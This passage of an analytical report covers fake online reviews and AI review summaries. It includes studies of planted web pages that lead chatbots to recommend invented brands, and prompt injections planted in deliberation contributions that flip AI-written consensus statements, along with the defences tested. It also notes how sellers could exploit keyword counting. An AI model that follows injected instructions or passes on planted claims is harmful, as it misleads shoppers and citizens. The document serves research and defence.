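The comparison of two products that both sell for $25 uses an average tax of 6.56 per cent, a fee of 2.9 per cent and a commission of 8 per cent. The last row of the table applies the same formula with Amazon's other common commission, 15 per cent.

| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
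| Profit on each extra sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed, 8% commission | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Extra sales needed, 15% commission | 3.4 | 20.9 |

Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for products that are cheap to make relative to their price. A low price alone makes no difference, because the price cancels out of the formula. The products in the Facebook groups weren't unusually low-priced either, with a median price of about $24 compared with $21 for the other products in the same search results.

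Gandhi and Hollenbeck assume that the product that costs less to make is the worse one. This may not always be true, since an efficient factory also has low costs, but it fits their later findings. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) defined quality as the probability that an honest reviewer has a five-star experience, and estimated it at 0.41 for products that bought reviews and 0.64 for those that didn't.

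Gandhi and Hollenbeck expect few fake negative reviews on Amazon because of the same arithmetic. A seller who wants to attack a competitor has to pay the competitor's full price and gets none of it back, and the customers the competitor loses may go to a different seller. This argument depends on reviewers having to buy the product, so it doesn't apply to a hotel site where anyone can post for free.

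### What shoppers believe and what they lose

Two surveys by Gandhi and colleagues found that people had a roughly realistic idea of how common paid-for fake reviews were on Amazon but almost no idea which products had them. In the first, 401 people surveyed in July 2023 thought on average that 31 per cent of products had such reviews, compared with 19 per cent in the researchers' data. Each respondent then saw ten product pages and estimated the probability that each product had paid-for reviews. The average estimate was 42 per cent for products that had them and 39 per cent for products that didn't. In the second survey, 100 respondents could also read a sample of the reviews, and the averages were 35.2 and 34.8 per cent respectively.

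The payment scheme makes the exact percentages hard to interpret. A respondent who answered x per cent earned x cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if it hadn't. Someone who believed the probability was 40 per cent would earn 52 cents on average by saying so, but 60 cents by answering zero. The tiny difference in answers between the two kinds of product is still informative, because anyone who could tell them apart would have earned more by doing so.

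To estimate the harm, Gandhi and colleagues modelled the market with and without fake reviews. They estimated that buying fake reviews raised a product's rating by 0.7 stars on average and its sales by about 25 per cent, while sales of honest sellers' products fell by about 4 per cent. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports slightly larger sales effects from the study's 2025 version, 27.2 and 4.4 per cent.

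The average loss to consumers is small. The 2024 draft puts it at 24 cents in its overview and 15 cents in its results, at most 1 per cent of a typical $25 price. One reason is that honest sellers cut their prices to compete, which benefits anyone who still buys from them. Another is that products with fake reviews make up only about 16 per cent of the sales in the model.

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, which reports an experiment with 10,000 people in the UK, found a much larger loss, about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Participants chose between five products at the same price on a site resembling Amazon, and one of the five was of poor quality. With so few options and no price cuts, the poor product could do more damage than in a real marketplace. The experiment is therefore better for understanding what happens when fakes reach a shopper, while the market model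 is better for estimating how much they cost shoppers overall. Teaching participants about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44 per cent.

The effect on Amazon is less clear. The 2024 draft says that fakes slightly increase its revenue, but a table in the same draft shows a fall of about 1 per cent. In the later version, which has the same title, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. According to UCLA Anderson Review, however, quietly deleting them is the worst policy for the platform's short-term revenue, because it loses the inflated sales without gaining any trust.

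### Telling fakes from real reviews

The reviews in the Facebook study predate ChatGPT. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people and chatbots can recognize reviews written by a language model. They took 25 reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more in a similar style. A representative sample of 288 UK adults read all 50 in random order, with details of each product, and marked each as real or fake. Seven chatbots did the same task three times each.

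| Judge | Real reviews recognized | Fakes caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% | 50.8% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1.3% | 50.7% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.0% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

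Guessing would give an average accuracy of 50 per cent. The study's own accuracy figures differ from those in the last column for some models, most of all for Gemma-3 (35.6 per cent in the study). With either set of figures, neither the chatbots nor the people did better than chance by any useful margin. The chatbots, including o1, which had written the fakes, mostly accepted everything as genuine. People were less trusting but no more accurate, and their average confidence was 67 out of 100.

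People in this test were suspicious of enthusiastic reviews, whether real or fake, so they caught fake praise more often than fake complaints. The chatbots tended to classify longer reviews as real. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36, which may be why several models scored below 50 per cent. A model that summarizes reviews works from much the same text, so telling it to ignore suspicious reviews would probably remove few fakes and might remove some honest praise.

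The study's subtitle overstates its evidence by calling fake reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines". The only machines tested were general chatbots from early 2025, with no special training in detection. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a purpose-built detector did well, and other work in which detectors failed on text from an unfamiliar model. The test also defined "fake" as written by AI, so a paid review from one of the Facebook groups would have counted as real.

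Platforms can use the links between reviewers and products, instead of the wording, to find products with bought reviews. One of the researchers behind the Facebook studies told the science magazine Nautilus that sellers have to buy their reviews from a fairly small number of people, so the same reviewers keep appearing on the same products. Gandhi and Hollenbeck report that a method based on these links identified products with bought reviews with 85.8 per cent accuracy. It works just as well when a language model has written the text, but it depends on reviewers using the same account repeatedly. Someone who opens a new account for every review would leave fewer links, though on Amazon each account would also need a purchase.

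### Removals and penalties

NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that the business review site removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11 per cent of the 70 million it received, up from 4.5 million in 2024. Automated systems caught more than 90 per cent of the fakes, and the company warns that people are using AI to produce them on a larger scale.

These figures cover only the fakes that Trustpilot found, so the 73 per cent rise could mean more fakes, better detection or both, and the 90 per cent excludes fakes that nobody noticed. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study, which estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on online marketplaces was probably fake. If that is roughly right for the reviews still visible after removals, a rate like the invented hotel's eight fakes in 100 would be quite ordinary.

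In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) introduced a rule that forbids buying or selling fake consumer reviews. The penalty can reach almost $52,000 per violation, UCLA Anderson Review reports. If a fake review earned a seller $20 in profit, a fine of that size would outweigh the gain once the chance of being fined exceeded about 1 in 2,600. The rule could therefore be a strong deterrent even with patchy enforcement, but only for sellers the FTC can find and fine. Because it covers consumer reviews, it also doesn't help an official who receives planted replies to a consultation.

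### Honest reviews written with AI help

Many honest customers use AI to translate or tidy up their reviews, so removing every review that a language model wrote would be a poor solution. *Hotel reviews changed when ChatGPT became available, study of Italian ban finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research by Weilong Gu and Martin Spann on how common such help may be. Italy restricted ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Gu and Spann compared Tripadvisor reviews of 1,930 Italian hotels with those of 2,979 hotels in Germany, France, Spain and Greece, where people could still use it. They subtracted the change in reviews in the other countries from the change in Italy to remove seasonal effects shared by all five.

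Access to ChatGPT was associated with more and longer reviews, especially from desktop computers. The reviews were also more subjective and more extreme in sentiment. Gu and Spann interpret this as a sign that AI makes reviews easier to write. They couldn't tell who had used ChatGPT, and the result depends on the assumption that reviews in Italy would otherwise have changed in the same way as elsewhere.

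If the finding is right, AI can alter the source opinions without anyone lying. A guest who had a pleasant stay may accept a draft that calls it unforgettable, and a summary will then report more enthusiasm than the guest felt. Detecting AI text wouldn't solve this, because a detector would flag that guest's review along with AI-written reviews from people who never stayed at the hotel, and it would miss five-star reviews that people were paid to write by hand.

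### Web pages that plant a brand

Some AI answers, apparently including Google's hotel overviews, draw on the open web as well as a platform's own reviews. Planted text can then enter through any page the search engine returns. In March 2026, Chinese state television exposed companies that posted fake reviews online to get popular Chinese chatbots to recommend invented brands.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured how well 12 models resist this. They saved ten search results for each of 225 real products and replaced the main brand in some of the pages with an invented one. They altered only the saved copies, so no false information reached the web. The fooled rate, the percentage of answers that recommended the invented brand, was zero in 275 trials with the original pages.

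With the top three pages altered, the share of cases in which a model was fooled ranged from 13.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8 per cent for the most vulnerable model, and averaged 42.7 per cent. A single altered page at the top of the results fooled the two weakest models in 27 per cent of cases. In any lower position, a single altered page fooled the six models in this part of the test in only 1 to 4 per cent of cases.

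These rates apply to planted pages that have already reached the top of the search results. The study didn't measure how often planted pages get there, but the top result for more than half of the queries was a page open to public contributions, such as a forum or blog.

The models recommended the invented brand less often when they had more prior knowledge of the market. They recommended it in 22.8 per cent of cases for phones and computers but in 81.7 per cent for restaurants. Without any web pages, different models tend to name the same phone brands but different restaurants, and the less their answers matched in a category, the more often they recommended a fake (a correlation of −0.65). They also recommended the fake less often when the genuine brands remained on the altered page. This is a problem for small hotels and little-known products, where readers most need other people's opinions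 and models have the least knowledge to check them against.

Models that were fooled often added support that none of the pages contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro described a nonexistent screen protector as popular in online communities, inventing a group of people who shared the planted opinion. Phrases of this kind were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended the fake as in answers that didn't.

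Luo and Chen tested four defences:

| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands | Fooled rate up 10.5 points on average | Made most closed models much worse |
| Keep only brands the model would name without web pages | Removed 95% | Also removed 68% of genuine recommendations |
| Keep only brands found in at least four of ten pages | Removed 90% | Also removed 63% of genuine recommendations |
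| Put edited and commercial pages before public contributions | Removed 17% | Removed no genuine recommendations |

The most surprising failure is the warning, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's fooled rate by 44 percentage points. Luo and Chen think it draws the model's attention to a name it would otherwise have ignored. Consistent with this explanation, they found that turning off reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before answering, lowered the fooled rate of two models by 9 and 18 points. Yet when models identified the fake and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they were fooled. This suggests that a little reasoning is worse than none, but that sustained checking helps.

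A review summarizer that required four sources in ten to agree would also drop the invented hotel's six reports of illness.

### Contributions that give orders to the summarizer

A language model receives both its instructions and the opinions as text, and it sometimes confuses the two. A participant in a deliberation can exploit this with a prompt injection, a contribution written so that the model follows it as an instruction instead of summarizing it. Organizers can't prevent this by restricting access, because a deliberation exists to let people submit text.

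In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested seven models on data from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people gave their opinions on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. For 62 questions, he replaced one opinion with an injected text and had the models write a group consensus statement. A classifier then labelled each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. The misalignment rate is the share of statements whose label changed, counting only cases where the model had represented the majority correctly before the attack.

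Planted texts had the most effect when groups were evenly divided. Texts pushing for agreement changed 79.2 per cent of ambiguous statements and 58 per cent of statements of disagreement to agreement. Texts pushing for disagreement changed 49.2 per cent of ambiguous statements and 35.3 per cent of statements of agreement to disagreement. Orders to the model generally had more effect than emotional appeals or false statistics, so the weakness seems to be that the model confuses opinions with instructions.

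Part of the effect in divided groups comes simply from changing the balance of opinion. If two people are for a policy and two against, replacing an opponent with any supporter creates a majority of three to one, and an accurate summary should change too. A fairer comparison would have put an ordinary opinion in the same place. This problem matters less for groups with a large majority, where one opinion in five shouldn't change the result.

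The thesis also tests a defence on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A separate model first deletes any injected texts it finds. Software then reduces each remaining opinion to a stance and a few reasons, which removes most of the original wording. The summarizing model is trained to count the stances before it writes.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and reduced opinions | 41.6% |
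| Detector, reduced opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector found and deleted more than 99 per cent of the injected texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still had the wrong stance afterwards. Most of these errors must have another cause, probably that the small model was bad at working out what the remaining people thought. That would explain why training it to count helped so much. It also means that the 57.9 per cent doesn't measure the damage done by the attacks alone.

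The full defence changed the stance of about 15 per cent of statements even without an attack. Reducing opinions to short lists of reasons may also lose the hesitation and unusual arguments that summaries already handle badly. According to the thesis, people who know which detector an organizer uses can adapt their texts to it.

An earlier version of the study, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025), covered three models. It found that the defence greatly reduced errors when a group was clearly for or against a policy. The thesis also reports progress on divided groups, with more than 75 per cent of ambiguous statements keeping their label. Both versions tested only small models, so they do not show how the strongest current models would respond.

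Counting stances worked here, while reasoning made models easier to fool in Luo and Chen's test. The results may differ because the trained model followed a set procedure, with one entry per person, while the chatbots' open-ended reasoning could lead them to accept a page's claims. If so, asking a summarizer to list and count opinions would be safer than asking it to be careful.

None of this helps against a contribution that contains no commands but doesn't come from a real participant. Ruhr-Uni-Bochum's *AI “swarms” could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* describes a warning in the journal *Science* that groups of AI personas could imitate a community and create the appearance of public agreement. The warning is a forecast rather than a measurement. But a detector that looks for commands would let such contributions through, and a model that carefully counts stances would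 count each one as a person.

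## Why summaries built on common themes favour fake reviews

A deliberation tool that counts each planted contribution as one person gives it no more weight than an honest one, but review summaries in online shops may give fake reviews more weight than honest ones. These summaries usually describe themes that many reviews share, and Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* that this gives fake reviews more influence than they have on the star average.

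The extra influence comes from how Amazon's system tallies opinion by keyword. It ignores reviews that mention none of the chosen keywords and counts the others once for each keyword they mention. Fakes therefore gain influence if they mention more of the keywords, on average, than honest reviews. Zhai and Ching call this overrepresentation.

### From similar wording to extra weight

Someone paid to praise a blender they have barely used can only write about general merits, such as quality or ease of use, while people who use it every day describe how it works in their own kitchens. Sellers also ask for long, enthusiastic reviews, so fakes should be longer, more positive and more alike than honest reviews. Software that searches for common themes should therefore find the ones that fakes repeat, and because nearly all fakes on Amazon are favourable, they should make opinion on those themes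 look better.

Zhai and Ching tested these steps on archived Amazon reviews of 3,389 products. They classified a review as fake if it gave five stars, earlier research had flagged the product's seller for buying reviews, and other research had flagged the reviewer for writing them. On average, 18 per cent of a product's archived reviews met all three conditions. Random classification mistakes would make the fake reviews and the others look more alike, so they would understate any difference between the two groups.

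The fakes averaged 58 words, compared with 46 for honest reviews and 43 for honest five-star reviews. They were also more alike. The average similarity between two reviews of the same product, where 1 means practically the same content, was 0.43 for fakes, 0.30 for honest reviews and 0.37 for honest five-star reviews. The fakes and the honest five-star reviews had almost the same tone, which GPT-4.1 rated at an average of 4.72 and 4.66 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5.

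The main test counted how many keywords each review mentioned. Zhai and Ching used the keywords Amazon displays for each product, and also ran two open-source topic-finding programs, BERTopic and Top2Vec. A review counted as mentioning a keyword if it contained the phrase or a sentence with nearly the same meaning. The last column of the table shows the share of all mentions that would come from fakes if 20 of 100 reviews were fake.

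| Source of the keywords | Mentions per fake review | Per honest review | Per honest five-star review | Fakes' share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 32% |
| BERTopic | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 25% |
| Top2Vec | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 31% |

All the differences between fakes and honest reviews are statistically significant, but much of the effect may come from the fakes' greater length. Fakes mention 55 per cent more of Amazon's keywords than honest five-star reviews, but only 17 per cent more per word (25 per cent more per character). An honest customer who praises a product at length would gain influence in much the same way.

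The table's average of 0.21 keyword mentions per honest review means that at least 79 per cent of honest reviews mention none of Amazon's keywords, because a review that mentions any keyword adds at least one to the total. Zhai and Ching's matching may be stricter than Amazon's own. But even by the counts that Amazon displays, products without suspicious reviews average 0.40 mentions per review, so on average at least 60 per cent of their reviews do not affect the keyword labels. Honest five-star reviews mention more keywords than honest reviews in general, so the counting favours satisfied customers even when there are no fake reviews.

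### How much influence the fakes gain

With Amazon's keywords, 20 fake reviews make 20 × 0.40 = 8 mentions and 80 honest reviews make 80 × 0.21 ≈ 17. The fakes are therefore 20 per cent of the reviews but supply about 32 per cent of the mentions. Someone who read ten of these reviews at random instead of the summary would see two fakes on average.

In their draft of January 2026, Zhai and Ching reported a much smaller difference. They grouped similar reviews with clustering software and found that 50.4 per cent of fakes fell into a group, compared with 41.7 per cent of honest reviews. These rates would raise the fakes' share only from 20 to 23 per cent. When they used another model to measure similarity, the difference between fakes and honest five-star reviews was no longer statistically significant (66.9 against 65.4 per cent). The size of the effect therefore depends on how it is measured,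 but the April figures are more relevant because they use Amazon's actual keywords and count every keyword that a review mentions.

For other cases, let f be the share of reviews that are fake and r the number of mentions per fake divided by the number per honest review. Then

fakes' share of mentions = f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

The ratio r is about 1.2 in the January draft and 1.9 in the April draft. The invented hotel happens to have almost the same ratio as the April draft. Its eight fake reviews mention three themes each, so they account for 24 of the 173 mentions, or 14 per cent.

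| Share of reviews that are fake | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 36% |
| 20% | 23% | 32% | 56% |
| 35% | 39% | 51% | 73% |

Fakes' larger share of mentions doesn't necessarily change the summary. Suppose that 60 per cent of honest mentions of a blender's noise level are favourable and that all the fakes praise it. If fakes made up 20 per cent of mentions, the same as their share of reviews, 68 per cent of all mentions would be favourable. If they made up 32 per cent, 73 per cent would be. The fakes' presence causes more of the distortion than their extra weight does. The extra weight matters mainly when a keyword is close to the threshold between a neutral and a positive label, and Amazon hasn't published that threshold.

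### What would make the gain larger

Sellers could reach a ratio of 5 with little effort. Each fake review would have to mention about one keyword on Amazon's list by Zhai and Ching's matching, or two by Amazon's own more generous counts. The list is public, and sellers could ask paid reviewers to use particular words.

Fake reviews can also concentrate on one theme. The hotel's fakes supply 14 per cent of all mentions but a third of the mentions of cleanliness, so they could change the cleanliness label while hardly affecting the others.

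Fake reviews may even determine which themes appear. On products without suspicious reviews, the least common keyword on Amazon's list appears in an average of 2.8 per cent of the reviews. If a theme needs roughly that share to be listed, a product with 100 reviews could have "premium feel" on its list because three fake ones praised it. No product in Zhai and Ching's data had more than eight keywords, so a planted theme could displace a real complaint.

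It is less clear whether fakes written by language models make the problem worse. In the test by Meng and colleagues, the model-written fakes were longer on average than the real reviews, but their lengths varied widely and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sellers can ask a model for a review of any length, so the average in one experiment is weak evidence of how long their fakes will be.

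Removing fakes before summarizing helps. Google told PhocusWire that it removes reviews it detects as fake and doesn't use them in its summaries. But a filter doesn't reduce the weight of the fakes it misses. If it caught ten of the 20 fakes, the other ten would make up 11 per cent of the remaining reviews but 19 per cent of the mentions. That would give them about as much influence as all 20 would have had on an unfiltered star average.

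Zhai and Ching warn that making the current algorithms more accurate would worsen the bias. This is plausible for software that finds themes, because a better version would recognize more of the praise that fake reviews repeat. The warning doesn't apply to better detection of fakes, or to a design that limits how much any one review can count.

### Keyword counts on Amazon

In the archive test, Zhai and Ching matched reviews to keywords themselves. To use Amazon's counts instead, they recorded 16,851 products from the results of 159 popular searches on 29 September 2025. (The January draft had 16,921 products and 163 searches.) Amazon shows how many reviews mention each keyword but not which ones, so this test compares products rather than reviews.

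The keyword coverage ratio is the number of keyword mentions divided by the number of reviews. A review that mentions three keywords counts three times, so the ratio can exceed 1, although the January draft describes it as a percentage of reviews. For the invented hotel, the ratio is 1.73.

Nobody outside Amazon knows which of these products have fake reviews, so Zhai and Ching used two proxies. The first is whether Amazon sells the product itself, as it does for about 30 per cent of the sample. Amazon rarely if ever buys fake reviews for these products, so they should have fewer fakes than products from other sellers. The second is the product's grade on RateBud, a commercial website that rates how credible a product's reviews are. Zhai and Ching treated products graded C to F, 11 per cent of the total, as suspect. This definition is broad, because 70 per cent of the suspect products have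 a C, which RateBud calls "Good".

| Comparison | Ratio where more fakes are likely | Ratio where fewer are likely |
|---|---|---|
| Other sellers' products and Amazon's own | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Grades C to F and grades A and B | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Grades D to F and grades A to C | 0.90 | 0.41 |

In every comparison, the ratio is higher for the group where fakes are more likely, and it is highest for the products with the worst grades. Zhai and Ching ruled out one technical explanation, that popular products lose mentions because Amazon lists at most eight keywords. Among products with fewer than eight keywords, the ratio was still 0.55 for suspect products and 0.31 for the rest.

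But the difference seems too large for fakes to explain. If fakes make a mentions each, honest reviews make b, and a share f of a product's reviews are fake, then

keyword coverage ratio = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Zhai and Ching assume that a and b are the same for all products. Under that assumption, the ratios of two groups of products with fake shares f₁ and f₂ differ by (f₁ − f₂) × (a − b). In the archive's figures, a − b is 0.19, so the ratios would differ by only 0.19 even if every review of the suspect products were fake and all other reviews were genuine, but the actual difference is 0.35.

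Amazon probably counts mentions more generously, so it is fairer to scale up both rates until the rate for honest reviews matches the 0.40 of unsuspicious products. The rate for fakes is then 0.76, and 98 per cent of the suspect products' reviews would have to be fake to produce the difference. Comparing products in the same category and on the same page of search results reduces the difference to 0.22, but the fake share would still have to be about 61 percentage points higher among suspect products. For Amazon's own products the corresponding figure is 29 points, which is more plausible but still high compared with the archive's average of 18 per cent.

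So either today's fakes repeat keywords much more than the archived ones did, or these products differ in other ways. One likely problem is that RateBud's grade depends partly on the quality of the review text, so repetitive reviews could lower a product's grade and raise its keyword coverage ratio even if nobody paid for them. Another is that Amazon shows a summary only when enough reviews share the same themes. A product with few reviews will therefore have a summary only if its reviews are unusually alike, and suspect products may tend to have fewer reviews. The archive test has neither problem, so it is better evidence that fakes mention more keywords.

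### Summaries a tenth of a star more positive

If fake reviews have extra influence, the summaries of suspect products should be more flattering than the products' ratings justify. Zhai and Ching used GPT-4.1 to estimate from each summary, on a scale of 1 to 5, the quality that shoppers would expect. They compared products in the same category and on the same page of search results, allowing for the average rating, the spread of ratings, the share of five-star reviews and the number of reviews.

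The summaries of suspect products scored 0.11 higher. Summaries of Amazon's own products scored 0.08 lower than those of other sellers' products. A tenth of a star is small, but half of the products in the sample had a rating between 4.3 and 4.6, so it could change which of two similar products looks better.

Language models judge tone imperfectly, but the result doesn't depend on GPT-4.1 alone. With a smaller model trained to predict star ratings from reviews, the difference for suspect products was 0.16. Amazon's own keyword labels, which need no outside scorer, were also more positive for suspect products. With a positive label worth 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1, the average was 0.05 higher, as if three in every eight suspect products had one of their eight keywords moved from neutral to positive.

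The size of the difference also fits the argument reasonably well. If a product is rated 4.4 stars and 20 per cent of its reviews are five-star fakes, its honest reviews average 4.25 stars. If the fakes have 32 per cent of the influence instead of 20, the average becomes 0.32 × 5 + 0.68 × 4.25 = 4.49, which is 0.09 higher than the star rating. The fakes' warmer wording would add no more than 0.02. This is only a rough check, because a summary isn't an average of stars and nobody knows how many of the suspect products' reviews are fake.

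The weakest result comes from the products with the best evidence of bought reviews, which earlier research had identified through links between reviewers. In the January draft, summaries of these products were only 0.02 to 0.03 stars more positive than expected. The April draft leaves this comparison out. Zhai and Ching sensibly explain the small difference by noting that Amazon had already deleted about 36 per cent of these products' fake reviews by 2023, and that products still on sale in 2025 were probably the better ones. But the larger estimates depend on RateBud's grades, or on comparing Amazon with other sellers, which differ from it in many ways.

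### The check on expensive products

Expensive products offer a way to separate the effect of fakes from those other differences. Zhai and Ching expect few fakes on these products because sellers refund fake reviewers the purchase price. If fakes cause the differences between Amazon's products and other sellers', these differences should disappear at high prices.

Among products that cost more than $100, other sellers' summaries are no more positive than Amazon's. The difference in keyword coverage also shrinks as the price rises. The estimates themselves move towards zero, so these results aren't just due to having too few products to detect a difference.

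This is probably the best evidence that fake reviews play some part, but it depends on the claim that sellers rarely buy them for expensive products. Zhai and Ching cite the founder of Fakespot, a service that detected fake reviews, who said the main buyers sell products for about $15 to $40. However, the price cancels out of Gandhi and Hollenbeck's break-even formula, so a high price alone shouldn't deter sellers. Fake reviews may still be rare on expensive products because reviewers have to pay first and trust a stranger to refund them.

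Cheap and expensive products also differ in ways other than how many fake reviews they have. A $15 phone case from an unknown seller may attract short, generic praise from honest buyers too, while an expensive camera from another seller may be much like one that Amazon stocks. Zhai and Ching ran the check only on the comparison with Amazon's own products, not on RateBud's grades. For summary sentiment, they also left out the controls for category and search page. The products compared above and below $100 may therefore be quite different kinds of goods.

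### Sales ranks after the summaries arrived

Amazon ranks products by sales, with a lower number meaning more sales. Zhai and Ching obtained daily ranks for 2022 to 2024 from Keepa, a service that tracks Amazon listings. They compared how the ranks of suspect products and other products changed after Amazon introduced its summaries in August 2023. In their main comparison, they matched products by category and page of search results.

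Suspect products' ranks improved by about 20 per cent relative to other products', enough to move a product from 12,500th to about 9,900th. The ranks of Amazon's own products worsened by about 11 per cent relative to other sellers'. Neither comparison shows a significant trend in the months before August 2023, and in both the groups' ranks diverge afterwards. This makes it less likely that suspect products were already gaining for some other reason.

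However, the result depends on counting grade C as suspect. When only grades D to F count, the ranks of suspect products worsened by about 20 per cent. Zhai and Ching call this largely consistent with their main result, but the estimate has the opposite sign and isn't statistically significant. It is compatible with anything from a 30 per cent improvement to a doubling of the rank number, so it doesn't refute the main result. Still, it means the evidence for that result comes almost entirely from products whose reviews RateBud considers "Good".

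Sales could also have affected the grades. RateBud graded the products in 2025, partly on how quickly they had gained reviews. A product that started selling well in late 2023 would have received many reviews in a short time, which might have lowered its grade. The comparison would then show suspect products gaining sales after August 2023 even if summaries had no effect.

The comparison with Amazon's own products avoids this problem, but the size of the difference it finds depends on how Amazon's role as seller is measured. Several sellers can share one product page on Amazon, so Zhai and Ching also measured how much of the time Amazon was the main seller. It was the main seller 80 per cent of the time for the products they class as Amazon's own, and 6 per cent of the time for the others. By this measure, the difference between the two groups should be about 33 per cent instead of 11. A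 change in how Amazon ran its own retail business at around the same time could also have affected these ranks.

A 20 per cent improvement in rank is also large for a difference of a tenth of a star. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that fake reviews that added 0.7 stars increased sales by a similar percentage. Ranks and sales aren't on the same scale, and a summary at the top of the reviews may persuade shoppers more than an equal difference in the rating would. But the summaries' extra praise seems unlikely to explain the entire change.

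The price check is inconclusive because, as Zhai and Ching point out in a note to the January draft, an expensive product with no fake reviews can still lose customers to a cheaper one with a flattering summary. The main comparison has the same problem. If shoppers switch from honest sellers to suspect ones, the gap between the two groups includes the honest sellers' losses, so the 20 per cent overstates what the suspect sellers gained.

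### Other designs for summaries

All of this depends on Zhai and Ching's reconstruction of Amazon's system, and their two drafts differ on one detail. In January they wrote that the software classifies the tone of what each review says about the keyword, and in April that it classifies the tone of the whole review. If the April version is right, a happy customer who complains about the noise would be counted as praising it. But the counts of mentions come from Amazon itself, so the system does seem to keep a tally by keyword.

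Zhai and Ching expect the bias on any platform that summarizes common themes, and name Apple's App Store as an example. It should be weaker where the design limits how much praise can affect the summary. Best Buy ranks complaints separately, so fake praise could displace honest praise but not a complaint. Apple requires the summary to match the app's overall rating, which should also limit the bias because each fake review counts only once in that rating.

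The argument doesn't directly apply to systems that give all the reviews to one language model, because no software discards the reviews without keywords. Repetition could still sway the model, though. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this by giving four models documents that opposed their initial answers to 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Several paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 63 to 68 per cent for different documents. However, when different documents did change an answer, it took fewer of them. A seller who asks a chatbot for 20 reviews gets what are more or less paraphrases of the same praise.

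Other research disagrees about whether models discount exact copies. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, cites an earlier finding that verbatim repetition from one source swayed models as strongly as a preference shared by several sources. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions. If models discount copies but not paraphrases, a seller would only have to vary the wording. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping copied records before the model reads them, so that copies add no weight.

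Asking the model would be an unreliable way to find out whether repetition had influenced its summary. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had mattered most to its answer, then checked by removing the documents one at a time. The model named the right document for only 26 per cent of the questions.

Answering a yes-or-no question is quite different from summarizing reviews, and a study of summaries suggests the opposite effect. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) changed the ratio of positive to negative reviews in the input and measured the tone of the output. The tone of the summaries generally changed less than that of the reviews. A model like that would understate the effect of 20 added fakes rather than exaggerate it. But the models in that study are now old, and the added reviews weren't written to resemble one another.

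No published experiment appears to add known fakes to a set of reviews and measure how the summary changes. Such an experiment would be inexpensive to run on either design. It would need to compare adding 20 fakes with adding 20 honest five-star reviews of the same length. Both would make the summary more positive, so only the difference between the resulting summaries would show whether repetitive wording gives fakes extra weight.

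## What readers do with a summary

A flattering or incomplete summary does harm only if it changes what people buy, read or write. Products with suspect reviews gained sales after Amazon introduced its summaries, but their sales ranks may have changed for other reasons. Experiments that control who sees a summary give clearer evidence. They show that summaries can change decisions a great deal, though the most striking result comes from unusual cases.

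### The UC San Diego purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues tested whether changing the tone of a review in a summary affects people's decisions. According to UC San Diego, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. The researchers chose extreme cases, in which a neutral or negative review had a positive summary. Participants said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading the summary and in 52 per cent after reading the review. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more after reading the summary, or about a dollar on a $25 product.

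According to the published abstract, people were 32 per cent more likely to buy. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, which is a 62 per cent increase relative to 52 per cent.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, despite the small number of participants. The reported chi-squared of 78 implies about 660 decisions, or nine or ten per person. The test treats those decisions as independent, which they aren't, but even a chi-squared a tenth as large would be statistically significant.

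It is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the change in tone. A summary is also shorter and tidier than a review, and the Amazon reviews in the revised study averaged about 2,200 tokens, or several pages. If the experiment used reviews of that length, some participants may have lost patience with them. A third group reading accurate summaries of the same reviews would have separated the effect of tone from that of length and tidiness.

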